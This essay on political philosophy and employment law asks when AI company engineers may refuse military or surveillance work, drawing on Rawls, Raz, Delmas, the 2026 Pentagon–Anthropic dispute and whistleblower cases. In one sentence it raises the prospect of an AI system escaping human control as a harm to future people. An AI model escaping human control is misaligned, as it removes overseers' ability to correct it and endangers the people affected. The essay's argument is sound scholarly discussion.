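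Rawls expects both civil disobedience and conscientious refusal to make a nearly just society more stable. A government that knows people will resist clear injustice has a reason to avoid it, and those who suffer injustice have an alternative to silent submission or revolt.

### Refusing to fight

Rawls does not list all the conditions for conscientious refusal, though he says a longer account could presumably supply them. He works out only the case of someone who refuses to take part in a war on grounds of political justice rather than religion.

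Rawls derives principles for the conduct of states from a second original position, in which representatives of different nations choose rules without knowing how large or powerful their own nation is. He thinks they would choose familiar rules. Peoples have equal rights, including the right to govern themselves and to defend themselves against attack. States must keep their treaties, except those made for something like an unjustified attack. Even in a just war, some forms of violence are forbidden. A state that accepted these rules would not fight for territory, economic gain or national glory.

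Rawls says that a soldier may appeal to the same rules to refuse an order if he reasonably and conscientiously believes that following it would plainly violate them. The soldier's natural duty not to become the agent of grave injustice to someone else outweighs his duty to obey. Rawls does not define a plain violation and says only that some cases are perfectly familiar.

Whether to join the army in the first place is a separate decision. Rawls holds that conscription takes away so much freedom that only the defence of liberty, at home or in other societies, can justify it. When conscription is justified, it shares the danger fairly, and a man who refuses without good reason leaves his share to others. He has good reason to refuse if the war is for economic advantage, because the state may not interfere with his basic liberty for such an aim and the attack would also wrong the people of the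 other country.

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the exemption from military service covered only those who opposed all war, not those who objected to a particular one. But Rawls thinks selective objectors are more useful than pacifists. States can easily tolerate a few complete pacifists, he argues, because they no more threaten the state's authority than celibate priests threaten marriage. Someone who refuses a particular war on grounds of justice challenges the government's reasons for fighting it, and if enough people do the same, the war may have to stop. Since governments often have predatory aims and most people defer to them about war, Rawls wants citizens to be generally willing to resist.

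A government could reply that it has secret intelligence a conscript has not seen, and that a country cannot defend itself if each conscript investigates the causes of a war for himself. This argument has some force when a country is under sudden attack. Rawls can answer that he allows refusal only when the lack of a just cause is sufficiently evident. His answer is less useful when the evidence is secret and the citizen has to decide how far to trust the people who hold it.

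### Gravity and probability

Rawls's most demanding claim about refusal applies before a conscript has received any unjust order. He writes that a conscript may have "a duty and not only a right to refuse" when the war's aims are doubtful enough and his officers are likely enough to give him flagrantly unjust orders. The commands must be flagrantly unjust, not merely unwise or unfair. The conscript does not have to know that he will receive such a command, but a mere possibility is not enough, since it exists in every army.

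A conscript cannot wait to see whether he will be ordered to commit an atrocity, because once he is in the army he may be unable to resist the order. The risk also builds up over time, so he would badly underestimate it if he looked only at the first month. Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance of receiving such an order in any given month. If the months are independent, his chance of receiving at least one over two years of service is about 21 per cent. At 10 per cent a month, it is about 92 per cent.

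These figures are only an illustration, since Rawls gives none. His conclusions vary with what the person knows and what he has to decide:

| Situation | What Rawls concludes |
|---|---|
| A soldier receives an order that plainly violates the rules of war | He may refuse the order |
| It is sufficiently evident that a war has no just cause | A conscript may refuse to serve in it |
| An army regularly violates the moral law of war | A conscript has a right to decline service |
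| The war's aims are dubious enough and flagrantly unjust commands likely enough | A conscript may have a duty to refuse |
| A state's wars are so likely to be unjust that this will hold for the foreseeable future | A person may reject military service altogether |

Probability matters most in the last two cases, where the conscript is predicting what his government and its officers will do, and less in the first two, where the wrong is already plain. Rawls joins dubious aims and likely unjust commands with "and", which suggests that a duty to refuse normally requires both. He does not say whether very dubious aims could make up for a somewhat lower chance of unjust commands.

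Doubt also matters morally elsewhere in Rawls's theory. He says that when a country's right to wage a war is uncertain, the limits on the means it may use are stricter. Soldiers in such a war may therefore have to refuse an order that would be acceptable in a clear case of self-defence.

Contingent pacifists, in the last row of the table, accept that a just war is possible but refuse to serve under present conditions, because the wars of states, particularly large and powerful states, are so likely to be unjust. Rawls thinks this can be "a perfectly reasonable position". But if three in four of a country's wars were unjust, someone who refused every one would be wrong about the fourth, and other people might lose their freedom because too few would defend it. A contingent pacifist has to argue that he could not reliably have told the just war from the others before he entered the military,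 and that fighting in an unjust war is worse than staying out of a just one.

### Raz on the right to disobey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Authority of Law* (1979), denied that citizens of a liberal state have a moral right to civil disobedience. He distinguished having a right to do something from being right to do it. The right to vote, for example, protects even people who vote for unjust policies. A right to civil disobedience would likewise protect people who break the law for a bad cause, such as keeping a minority out of a school.

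Raz thought that whether people have a right to civil disobedience depends on how the state treats political participation. Everyone is entitled to take part in politics, and because a liberal state already protects this by law, he saw no basis for a further right to take part illegally. If a state bans opposition parties, however, it denies its citizens something they are entitled to, and they may organise a party as if the law allowed it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Raz accepted that individual acts of disobedience can be justified in liberal states, but their justification has to come from the merits of the cause and the act rather than from a general right.

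His disagreement with Rawls is smaller than it looks. Rawls speaks of a right to civil disobedience only for people who face a clear and substantial injustice and meet the other conditions Rawls sets. That right would not cover a campaign to keep children out of a school because of their race.

A more serious reply to Raz is that equal legal rights do not give people equal influence. A small minority may vote in every election for fifty years and lose each time. The philosopher David Lefkowitz argues that public disobedience can help such citizens take part more effectively, and defends a moral right to it even in a state with legitimate authority. *A Right to Break the Law?* (2023) defends Raz against some recent challenges, but finds that his conclusion depends on the purpose of civil disobedience. His argument holds if the purpose is to prevent very grave injustices, as Rawls supposes,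 but there can be a right to civil disobedience if the purpose is to correct failures of democracy. The article does not recommend changing to the democratic view, and warns that protesters who claim a right commit themselves to a particular understanding of their protest. People protesting against torture, for instance, may not want to describe their complaint as a lack of influence.

Raz's argument from participation is also much weaker against conscientious refusal. A conscript who refuses to fight is not seeking more political influence. He may have voted, spoken freely and lost fairly, and still have a duty not to kill people in an unjust war.

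### Delmas on the duty to resist

Rawls mostly asks when people are permitted to disobey the law, but Candice Delmas argues that they are sometimes obliged to, for the same reasons usually given for obeying it. A review of her book *A Duty to Resist* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that she was motivated partly by the fact that Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King tended to describe what they did as a duty, while philosophers have mostly discussed whether they had a right to do it.

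In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas bases one of her arguments on Rawls's own starting point, the natural duty to support just institutions. Someone who quietly obeys while those institutions commit serious wrongs may be helping to make them less just. Delmas concludes that the duty can require resistance even in a basically legitimate state. Depending on the injustice, she thinks it can call for educating others, protesting, disobeying covertly or exposing state secrets. She makes similar arguments from fairness, the duty to help people in danger and the ties of political membership.

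Rawls's text gives Delmas some support. He says the natural duty of justice includes helping to establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when the burden on oneself is not too great. He also says that a conscript may have a duty to refuse. But that is a duty not to take part in a wrong, whereas most of the duties Delmas defends require people to act against wrongs that others commit. A conscript can refuse by staying at home, while acting against the war might require him to hide deserters or leak military plans, at much greater risk to himself and others.

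Critics doubt that the traditional arguments for obeying the law go this far. Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books' *A Duty to Resist* observes that Delmas describes the connection between these arguments and a duty to resist in several ways. On the strongest reading, the arguments already contain that duty, but the reviewer thinks it would be surprising if Rawls's duty of justice sometimes required rioting or other public violence. In a passage that LSE (2019) quotes, Delmas says her account could be either an alternative to defences of the duty to obey or an extension of them.

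Delmas is right that a duty to support just institutions cannot be only a duty to obey them, because people could then fulfil it completely while those institutions took away their neighbours' rights. But her critics correctly point out that a duty to oppose injustice does not by itself require anyone to break the law. Someone who can oppose injustice effectively by voting, campaigning or going to court can meet that duty legally. To establish that a person must break the law, Delmas also needs to show that legal means would fail, that the illegal act has a reasonable chance of helping, and that it would not require more sacrifice than morality can demand.

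## Whether Rawls's account fits an AI company

Rawls wrote about citizens who receive a summons or a military order from their own government. An AI engineer receives assignments from a manager, and the model she works on may go to another country's army. Anyone applying Rawls's account to her must first decide what has to be nearly just: the state that buys the model, the company that makes it, or the world in which people use it.

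### The state, the company and the world

The state is the most natural candidate. Rawls asks citizens to put up with some unjust laws because a democratic constitution gives them a share in making laws and a chance to correct them. People disagree about whether the United States is nearly just, and Rawls offers no measure that would settle it. A critic can cite the government's retaliation against Anthropic, and a defender can cite the federal court ruling against it, since courts in a corrupt system seldom rule against the government.

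A state can also treat its own citizens well and still fight unjust wars, as Rawls expected large powers to do. Some customers are not democracies. Dragonfly, the search app that led Jack Poulson to leave Google, would have applied the censorship rules of a one-party state, so nobody could have asked him to respect the wishes of an electorate.

The company is harder to fit into the theory. Rawls's principles apply to the "basic structure", the major institutions that shape people's rights and prospects, such as the constitution, property law and the economy. Private associations are largely free to run their own affairs within those rules. But in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI systems have become part of the basic structure where they help decide who gets bail, welfare or a loan. Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, concludes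 that a company cannot justify such a system by its private goals, and that the system's developers have a duty to test it beforehand and explain its performance in non-technical language. An engineer who refuses to release an untested welfare tool can therefore appeal to political justice, even if the company treats its staff well.

The world has no common constitution or legislature, so it cannot be nearly just in Rawls's sense. An engineer can still appeal to the rules Rawls thinks nations would agree on, such as limits on how they fight wars, but there is no world majority whose decisions she would have to respect.

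Rawls's account fits best when a citizen of a democracy objects to serving its government. Executives and officials who defend military contracts usually have this case in mind.

### The argument from democratic authority

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An elected government may decide how to defend the country.
2. The company serves that government lawfully.
3. Citizens of a nearly just society should support such decisions, including some they think mistaken.
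4. So the company's staff should not obstruct the work.

Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, gave an early version of this argument in *Technology and the US military* (2018), when Microsoft was bidding for the JEDI contract and Google had just dropped out. He pointed out that civilian authorities control the American military, "including the executive branch, the Congress and the courts". He wrote that Microsoft would argue for better laws on military AI but would not withdraw from the market. A few months later, nearly 100 employees asked the company to cancel a contract worth almost $500 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNN (2019) that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies".

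Officials and company heads made the same case in 2026. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, Breaking Defense reported. In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to a person cited in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reports that he also told employees they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but they did not get to weigh in. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told Fortune (2026) that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law requires in choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy".

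These remarks reflect a serious worry that if several hundred AI researchers could decide what an army may use, each would have far more influence over defence than an ordinary voter. AI researchers are few, highly paid and unlike the general population. People who welcome the refusals of 2026 might object if engineers with the opposite politics refused to maintain the software behind a vaccination programme that a large majority had voted for.

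### Who speaks for the majority

The first premise is true of most decisions about defence, but it is less clear that the Pentagon's contract terms expressed the will of a majority. Rawls describes a duty to comply with laws that a legislative majority has passed, or with executive acts that such a majority supports. Hegseth introduced "any lawful use" terms by an order to his officials. On 27 February 2026, the day his deadline for Anthropic expired, a Democratic congressman from California objected in a letter that the reported ultimatum would sidestep congressional oversight (Office of Representative Whitesides (2026)). A Democratic senator insisted in a letter of the same date that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands" (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). Although two letters are not a vote of Congress and Hegseth answers to an elected president, an engineer who objected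 to the ultimatum was not defying a settled view among members of Congress.

That day the White House also posted that the decision on how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", as TechSpot reported. This is a good reason for a company not to interfere in a battle, but it doesn't oblige the company to sell to the military. American law generally lets suppliers choose their customers unless the government invokes a statute such as the Defense Production Act, so a company that declines a contract is using a freedom that the majority has left it.

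Luckey fears that this freedom could give executives "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". His fear would be justified if only one company could supply the military. Several can, so when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost one model but still had others. But the staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted their companies to jointly maintain the same limits. If every capable developer had done so, a few private firms would have restricted the armed forces in ways that Congress had not.

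Objectors therefore face a trade-off. If the company can easily replace an engineer, her refusal doesn't stop the government from doing anything, but it also achieves little. An engineer whose refusal would end a programme might prevent a great wrong, but that power gives her more need to explain why a private person should have it.

The second premise, that the company acts lawfully, only partly settles the question, because Altman himself does not treat the law as the only limit. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that, in answers to questions on X, he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". If Congress had authorised the surveillance and the courts had allowed it, he would be setting his own reading of the Constitution against theirs, even if he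 said he was deferring to a higher law. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* records that in the same exchange he said unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. The two positions are compatible only if deference to elected leaders has limits, and an engineer can ask why her limits should be the same as his.

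### Declining work and breaking the law

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a duty to obey the law does not include a duty to do a particular job. Rawls's argument may oblige a citizen to pay a somewhat unfair tax, but not to work for the tax office. Similarly, a voter who accepts that the government may buy targeting software has not promised to write it.

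A general duty to accept defence assignments would be more like conscription, which Rawls allows only in defence of liberty and through a law that shares the danger fairly. The duty would burden people with useful skills without any such law, and it would fall only on those whose employer happened to win the contract.

Defenders could reply that AI researchers have benefited unusually from American institutions and owe something in return. Rawls does think that well-placed people who have taken advantage of the political system, for example by winning public office, have an obligation to their fellow citizens to uphold a just constitution. But people uphold a constitution by respecting elections and court rulings, and an engineer who resigns from a military project has not violated either.

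Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience are strict partly because too much lawbreaking can weaken respect for the constitution. A lawful refusal carries much less of that risk, so it can be justified by a lesser injustice. It may still need a good reason, because it can break a promise or leave other people worse off.

| Act | Does it break the law? | What the reasons for it must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
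| Turning down a job at a developer | No | Very little |
| Refusing an assignment, or resigning | Usually not | Promises to the employer and burdens on colleagues |
| Occupying an office in protest | Yes, usually as trespass | The duty to obey the law, and the disruption |
| Refusing conscription | Yes | The duty to obey the law, and fairness to those who serve |
| Secretly weakening a model | Sometimes | Deceit, and danger to people who rely on the model |

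The word "obstruct" in the conclusion blurs these differences, because sabotaging software prevents the government from carrying out its decision, while declining to write it leaves the government free to find someone else.

People can also support a democratic decision while continuing to judge it. Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019) makes this reply to Nadella, arguing that scientists must consider how a government may use their work even when that government is a democracy. Its main example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos. When physicists there began to doubt whether they could decently go on building the bomb, he persuaded them that its use was a question for statesmen and soldiers. He later told President Truman that he had blood on his hands. The article accepts that the headset might be worth building, for instance if it helped soldiers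 tell civilians from combatants, but objects to Microsoft using the customer's democratic credentials as a reason not to ask whether it is.

Luckey gives a more practical answer, that the chain of command, not a company, is responsible for the use of force (Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026)). Officers are responsible for the strikes they order. But an engineer may know things about a model that officers don't, such as how often it confuses an ambulance with an army truck, and they can take this into account only if she has considered how the model will be used and told someone.

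Opinio Juris also argues that Nadella was wrong to speak of withholding technology, since Microsoft was developing something new for the army under a contract that called for "increased lethality". This difference affects what a refusal denies the elected government. A company that refuses to sell soldiers a product everyone else can buy treats them worse than its other customers and needs a reason for doing so, whereas an engineer who refuses to build a weapon for them takes away nothing that they or anyone else already had.

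### People who had no vote

The argument from democratic authority applies to citizens, and many people who build AI for the American government are citizens of other countries. Sofia Liguori, an Italian who worked in London, presumably has no vote in the United States or Israel. Rawls's duty of justice requires people to support the just institutions that apply to them. American policy has a claim on Americans because it comes from a decision their voters share, and she was not one of those voters. Smith acknowledged this in 2018, when he wrote that employees who live in or come from other countries might not want to work on certain projects.

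Foreigners still have some duty to respect another country's democracy. A London engineer should not sabotage American defence software, just as a tourist should not tamper with ballot boxes. But declining to help a foreign army does not interfere with its country's self-government. If the British government joined in the policy, British staff would also have to consider their own elected leaders' decision.

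Secrecy weakens the argument even for Americans. Rawls expects a majority to correct its mistakes once people point them out, but voters cannot reconsider a use of AI they never hear about. Gabriel draws on Rawls's publicity condition, that the grounds of a society's institutions should stand up to public scrutiny. He applies it to civilian systems, such as those for hiring and credit, but it is relevant to military ones too.

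Voters may reasonably let an army keep its operations secret, but they have less reason to accept secrecy about the rules. OpenAI published wording from its agreement with the Pentagon, so citizens could argue about what it permitted. The public knows the terms of Google's agreement mainly through a leak. An engineer told to respect the public's judgement of those terms can fairly answer that the public has had little chance to form one.

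Other people affected by military AI have no vote. Rawls's tenants may win the next election, but a family living near a foreign target will never be part of the majority. People not yet born cannot vote either, although they may suffer most if an AI system escapes human control. For Rawls, neither group's claims depend on a vote. An engineer who refuses for the sake of people abroad can appeal to his idea that representatives of nations do not know which country they belong to. One who fears a lasting catastrophe can appeal to his view that the present generation owes later ones a just share of what it has.

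Foreigners and future people have no vote, but that does not cancel a government's authority. Nearly every important policy, from trade to energy, affects them, so if it did, no government would have any authority. The engineer was not elected to represent them either, and she may be wrong about what they want. According to Dennis, the drone manufacturer Cameron Chell supplies aircraft for use in Ukraine, and many Ukrainians would be dismayed if his engineers stopped work out of concern for them. Outsiders' lack of a vote means only that the engineer cannot dismiss a harm to them on the ground that a majority approved it.

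### Whether a company resembles a state

Rawls's reasons for obeying a government might carry over to an employer if a company is itself a kind of government. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that it is. In her view, government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. Most American employers can do this, and they can often dismiss workers even for what they say or do outside working hours. Anderson calls this government private because workers have no say in how it treats them, and she thinks most workplaces are dictatorships rather than democracies.

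Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defend the comparison between firms and states in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016). They build on the political scientist Robert Dahl's argument that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a firm. They answer several objections, including that shareholders own the company, that workers lack the expertise to run it, and that workers consented to its authority and can leave. They maintain that owning shares does not in itself entitle shareholders to rule the company's workers.

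The objection that people can leave is the most important one for AI staff. Janice Bellace, a specialist in employment law, put the American position bluntly in Knowledge at Wharton when she said that if employees dislike what an employer does, "they can quit". Few citizens can leave their country so easily. Anderson replies that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. People can also move between towns fairly easily, and nobody thinks this makes town council elections unnecessary.

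AI researchers can usually leave more easily than the low-paid workers who most concern Anderson. As Chell told Dennis, Google's staff "can afford to have whatever position they want" because of their salaries. Leaving is harder for someone whose visa depends on the job, or whose skills are useful only to a few developers that all supply the same army. Leaving also does not help the people on whom the army uses the model.

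An employer who argues that staff have no cause for complaint because they are free to leave must accept that they are free to leave for reasons of conscience. The employer cannot also tell them that respect for democracy requires them to stay on the project.

Rawls's duty to put up with unjust laws does not transfer to a company's orders, whether the company is seen as a set of contracts or as a government. If it is only a set of contracts, its staff owe what they agreed to. If it is a government, its staff have no vote, and Rawls's argument depends on citizens sharing power and taking turns at losing. He contrasts a democracy with a society whose members believe that God has appointed the sovereign. Subjects there have only "the right of suppliants", which means they may plead but may not disobey if the sovereign refuses. The Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 were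 in much the same position, except that they could resign.

Giving staff real votes would change their obligations. Knowledge at Wharton describes two bills in the US Congress. One would have let employees elect 40 per cent of the board at very large companies, and the other would have let them elect a third. An engineer whose colleagues had debated a contract and voted for it would have more reason to accept the result than one who learned of the contract from the news. Peter Cappelli, a professor of management, doubts that polling staff would work, and asks what a company should do if 20 per cent say no and keep complaining. Democracies face the same problem, and usually go ahead but excuse some conscientious objectors.

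Giving employees a vote would not help people outside the company, however. Staff who own shares might vote for a lucrative contract they should refuse. If they voted against it, Luckey could complain that the decision had passed from the chief executive to employees whom the public hadn't elected either.

### What objectors still owe

Even if an employee has no duty to accept the majority's view of a project, she still has duties to the people around her. Rawls holds that joining a private association creates obligations if its aims are legitimate and its arrangements fair. An engineer who took a signing bonus and promised to finish a project should normally finish it or return the money. She should give the notice she agreed to and explain her work to whoever takes over, unless the work is so wrong that handing it over would also be wrong.

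What an employee promised depends on what she knew when she joined. Maurice Schweitzer, another Wharton professor, says that people who thought they worked for a search engine and discover they work for a defence contractor may feel that the company has broken a psychological contract. Cappelli advises companies to tell applicants what kinds of projects they take on, so that anyone uncomfortable with them can go elsewhere. Someone hired after such a warning has less reason to complain than someone who joined Google in 2019 because of its AI Principles. She may still refuse if she learns something new or changes her mind for good reasons, but she should expect to bear more of the consequences.

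An objector's colleagues may have to do the work she turns down. If five team members take turns answering an army's urgent requests and one refuses, the other four must each take 25% more of these shifts. One of the four may share her objection but be unable to risk losing their job. The objector can partly make up for the extra work by taking the night shifts for other customers. People who protest together also acquire obligations to one another, as Rawls observes of political groups. If Ben has promised Chloe that he will refuse the work if she does, he wrongs her by backing out after she has told their manager.

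Garcia (2022), in *Rethinking Acts of Conscience*, separates whether a refusal is justified from how to carry it out. Building on Rawls's duty of civility, he proposes seven principles for carrying out a refusal. An objection should be sincere, come from the person's core values, contain no obvious errors of fact or logic, and be more than a demand for freedom. Objectors should also avoid turning everything into a matter of conscience, look for a reasonable compromise, and care about the common good.

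At an AI company, the principle about errors means that an engineer should find out what a contract permits before denouncing it. She should not claim that a model chooses targets if she knows only that an army has bought it. To illustrate the warning against overusing conscience, Garcia says that a baker who sells a mass-produced cake for a wedding has little personal stake in it, while a composer who writes music for the couple has a large one. An engineer who maintains a spreadsheet program that the army also uses is more like the baker, and one who trains a targeting model is more like the composer.

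The comparison does not hold in one respect. Garcia is largely concerned with customers such as same-sex couples, whom a refusal may humiliate, and with everyone's need to buy ordinary things without passing a moral test. A refusal does not harm an army in these ways. But an objector's colleagues may have friends or relatives in the army, and the objector can turn down military work without calling soldiers murderers.

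Civility also rules out some easy ways of avoiding a dispute. Cappelli points out that technology workers can quietly stay off projects they dislike or "just not work on them very hard". An open refusal makes a compromise possible, such as letting the engineer fix safety faults in a military product while someone else adds new features.

Some posts allow no compromise because nobody else can make the decision. Garcia cites John F. Kennedy, who promised during his presidential campaign to resign if the office ever required him to violate either his conscience or the national interest. Likewise, an executive who opposes all military work should resign from a company that has openly chosen to do it, rather than use her position to delay every contract.

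## How grave an injustice must be

Rawls held that protesters should normally break the law only over a substantial and clear injustice. An engineer who turns down an assignment usually breaks no law, so she needs less justification, though it is harder to say how much less. If any disagreement were enough, a company could hardly plan its work, but if only atrocities counted, its staff would have to help with many serious wrongs.

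Legislatures, courts and professional bodies have faced the same question in other kinds of work and have drawn the line in at least five places: illegality, manifest wrong, conflict with a clear public policy, danger to the public, and the objector's own sincere conviction. These rules serve different purposes, such as setting whether a company may punish someone for refusing (labour statutes) or whether a court may punish a soldier for obeying (criminal law). Garcia distinguishes when an authority should make room for a claim of conscience from when a person is justified in acting on one. For example, an engineer can be right to refuse even if she has no legal claim to her job.

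### Illegality

Section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who refuses to take part in "an activity that would result in a violation of state or federal statute". The section, reproduced on FindLaw, also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaches of local, state or federal regulations. An employer who retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

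The section gives less protection to people who refuse than to people who report. Subsection (b) protects an employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation, but subsection (c) contains no such words. Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* cites a 2016 federal decision that treats reporting and refusing separately under the statute. Read literally, subsection (c) protects an employee who refuses only if she is right about the law. Suppose an engineer thinks a plan to collect medical posts from the web is illegal, but a court later finds it lawful. She would have been safer reporting the plan than refusing to work on it, which is odd, because a report to the authorities usually causes the company more trouble.

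This test is attractive because nobody has to examine the objector's conscience. It also avoids the conflict with democracy, since someone who refuses to break a law is upholding the majority's decision. But the test doesn't depend on how grave the wrong is, so it covers an objection to a missing permit but not one to a cruel, lawful project. Sometimes it even protects the wrong person. In the American South under segregation, it would have covered a waiter who refused to serve a Black customer at a counter that the law reserved for whites, but not a waiter who refused to turn her away.

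For AI staff, the main gap in the illegality test concerns contracts that allow "any lawful use". An engineer who relied on the test could not refuse anything such a contract permits. Anyone who agrees with Dario Amodei that existing law does not deal with AI surveillance cannot also accept existing law as the threshold for refusing.

### Manifest wrong

Armies depend on obedience, but the law of war limits it. *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* (Green, 1993) gives the customary rule that a subordinate must disobey orders so manifestly illegal that he knows, or ought to know, that they are unlawful. In 1958, an Israeli military court tried border police who had shot dozens of Arab villagers for breaking a curfew the villagers had not heard about. The court said that a manifestly unlawful order has something like a black flag flying over it.

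*Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* sets out the version of the rule in Article 33 of the court's founding treaty. Someone who commits a crime under orders remains responsible for it unless three conditions all hold: he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order "was not manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* describes the article as a contested compromise. The court first discussed the defence in 2024, in three pages of an 822-page judgment, so it has given soldiers little guidance on how to apply the rule.

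A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. In most armies he may also refuse an order that is less clearly unlawful, because only lawful orders bind him, but he risks a court later finding that the order was lawful. He has a defence for obeying an unlawful order if he did not know it was unlawful and its illegality was not obvious. Older authorities gave him less room to refuse. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* quotes a rule from a 1952 treatise, edited by the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, that every soldier has a duty to obey orders "not obviously unlawful". Under that rule, a soldier who only suspects that an order is unlawful has to carry it out.

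A soldier under fire has little time and may know less than his officers, which is a good reason to demand obedience in doubtful cases. An engineer usually has days or weeks, and can ask questions. She should at least refuse when the test is met, since nobody should help with a wrong that any decent person would recognise, but it is much too demanding to allow her to refuse only then.

Software also tends to hide wrongs that would otherwise be manifest. A policeman told to shoot a farmer can see whom he would harm, but an engineer who matches two lists of names may see nothing alarming, even if someone will use the result to choose whom to arrest. Article 33 partly deals with this problem, because a soldier who knows that an order is unlawful has no defence, even if the illegality would not be obvious to others. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has measured how often a targeting model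 mistakes civilians for fighters cannot excuse herself by saying that the danger wasn't obvious to outsiders.

### Conflict with a clear public policy

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid form of the diarrhoea drug loperamide for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to continue with the original.

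Pierce told her superior that continuing the work would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would not have fallen, but after a meeting in June, she believed that the company was demoting her and considered her unfit for promotion. She resigned the next day and then sued.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". This protection was new, but the court found that Pierce did not qualify for it. Courts can find such a policy in legislation, regulations, earlier judgments and sometimes a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the interests of the profession probably would not count, and neither would an employee's "personal morals".

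The judgment surveys cases from other states that show roughly when a dismissed employee can sue. A Californian could sue after he alleged that his employer had dismissed him for refusing to help fix retail prices. A Colorado nurse could not sue after she refused to cut her staff's overtime because she believed patients would suffer. In Pennsylvania, a steel salesman lost his case after warning his managers that a new product was dangerous. The nurse and the salesman may have been right, but they could not identify a specific public rule that their employers wanted them to break.

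Pierce lost for similar reasons. She called saccharin controversial rather than harmful, and her lawyer conceded that she did not intend to ask the jury whether it was safe. Ortho also needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration to test the drug on people, so her laboratory work could not yet hurt anyone. The court said the case would have been "far different" if the agency had refused permission and Ortho had gone ahead anyway.

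The majority also warned that "chaos would result" if one doctor could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project continued. This is a good argument against giving Pierce a veto, but protecting her job would not have given her one. Ortho had already removed her from the project and could have continued without her. The court recognised the difference when it added that its opinion did not restrict an employee's right to refuse work she thought unethical, though it held that Pierce had no right to keep her position.

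In his dissent, Justice Pashman argued that Pierce should have had a trial. He cited the Nuremberg Code, the American Medical Association's guidelines, and the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets standards for medical research. Under all three, doctors should avoid experiments whose risks are not justified. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them. So part of her difficulty was that she had cited a general oath when more specific standards were available.

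Six years later, New Jersey passed the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. The act (*Retaliatory action prohibited*, New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023) protects someone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" conduct that she reasonably believes is illegal, fraudulent or "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy". That policy must concern public health, safety or welfare, or the environment. Unlike the Californian section, the act plainly covers someone who refuses because of a reasonable but mistaken belief about the law.

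The toxicologist Myron Mehlman won under this act. In September 1989 he visited Mobil's Japanese subsidiary to lecture managers on the health hazards of petrol. By his account, one of them told him that their regular petrol contained more than 5 per cent benzene, a toxic chemical, and that equipment to reduce it would cost several hundred million dollars. "You reduce it or do not sell it," Mehlman answered. Mobil suspended him within two weeks and soon dismissed him. The company said that he had a conflict of interest involving his wife's publishing firm, and that the managers who dismissed him did not know what he had said in Tokyo. The Japanese manager denied giving him the figure. The jury believed Mehlman and awarded him about $3.4 million in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages.

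In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the verdict by four votes to two. The majority accepted a Japanese petroleum industry guideline as part of the evidence of public policy because it worked much like regulation in practice. Mehlman did not have to know the exact source of the policy when he spoke up, provided his belief was objectively reasonable. The harm had to threaten the public, not only the employee, but that public could live in another country. An AI engineer in New Jersey could therefore base a claim on a danger to people abroad.

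A judge must still find that a clear policy exists. Under the New Jersey Courts' model instructions for claims based on Pierce's case, the judge tells jurors what the policy is, and they decide whether the employer dismissed the worker for a reason connected with it. The requirement of a clear policy protects companies from having to satisfy every employee's private morality. It also means that the test works best for long-known dangers, such as benzene, that officials and industries have already written about.

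### Danger to the public

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, engineers must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers must also withdraw from a project if the employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards.

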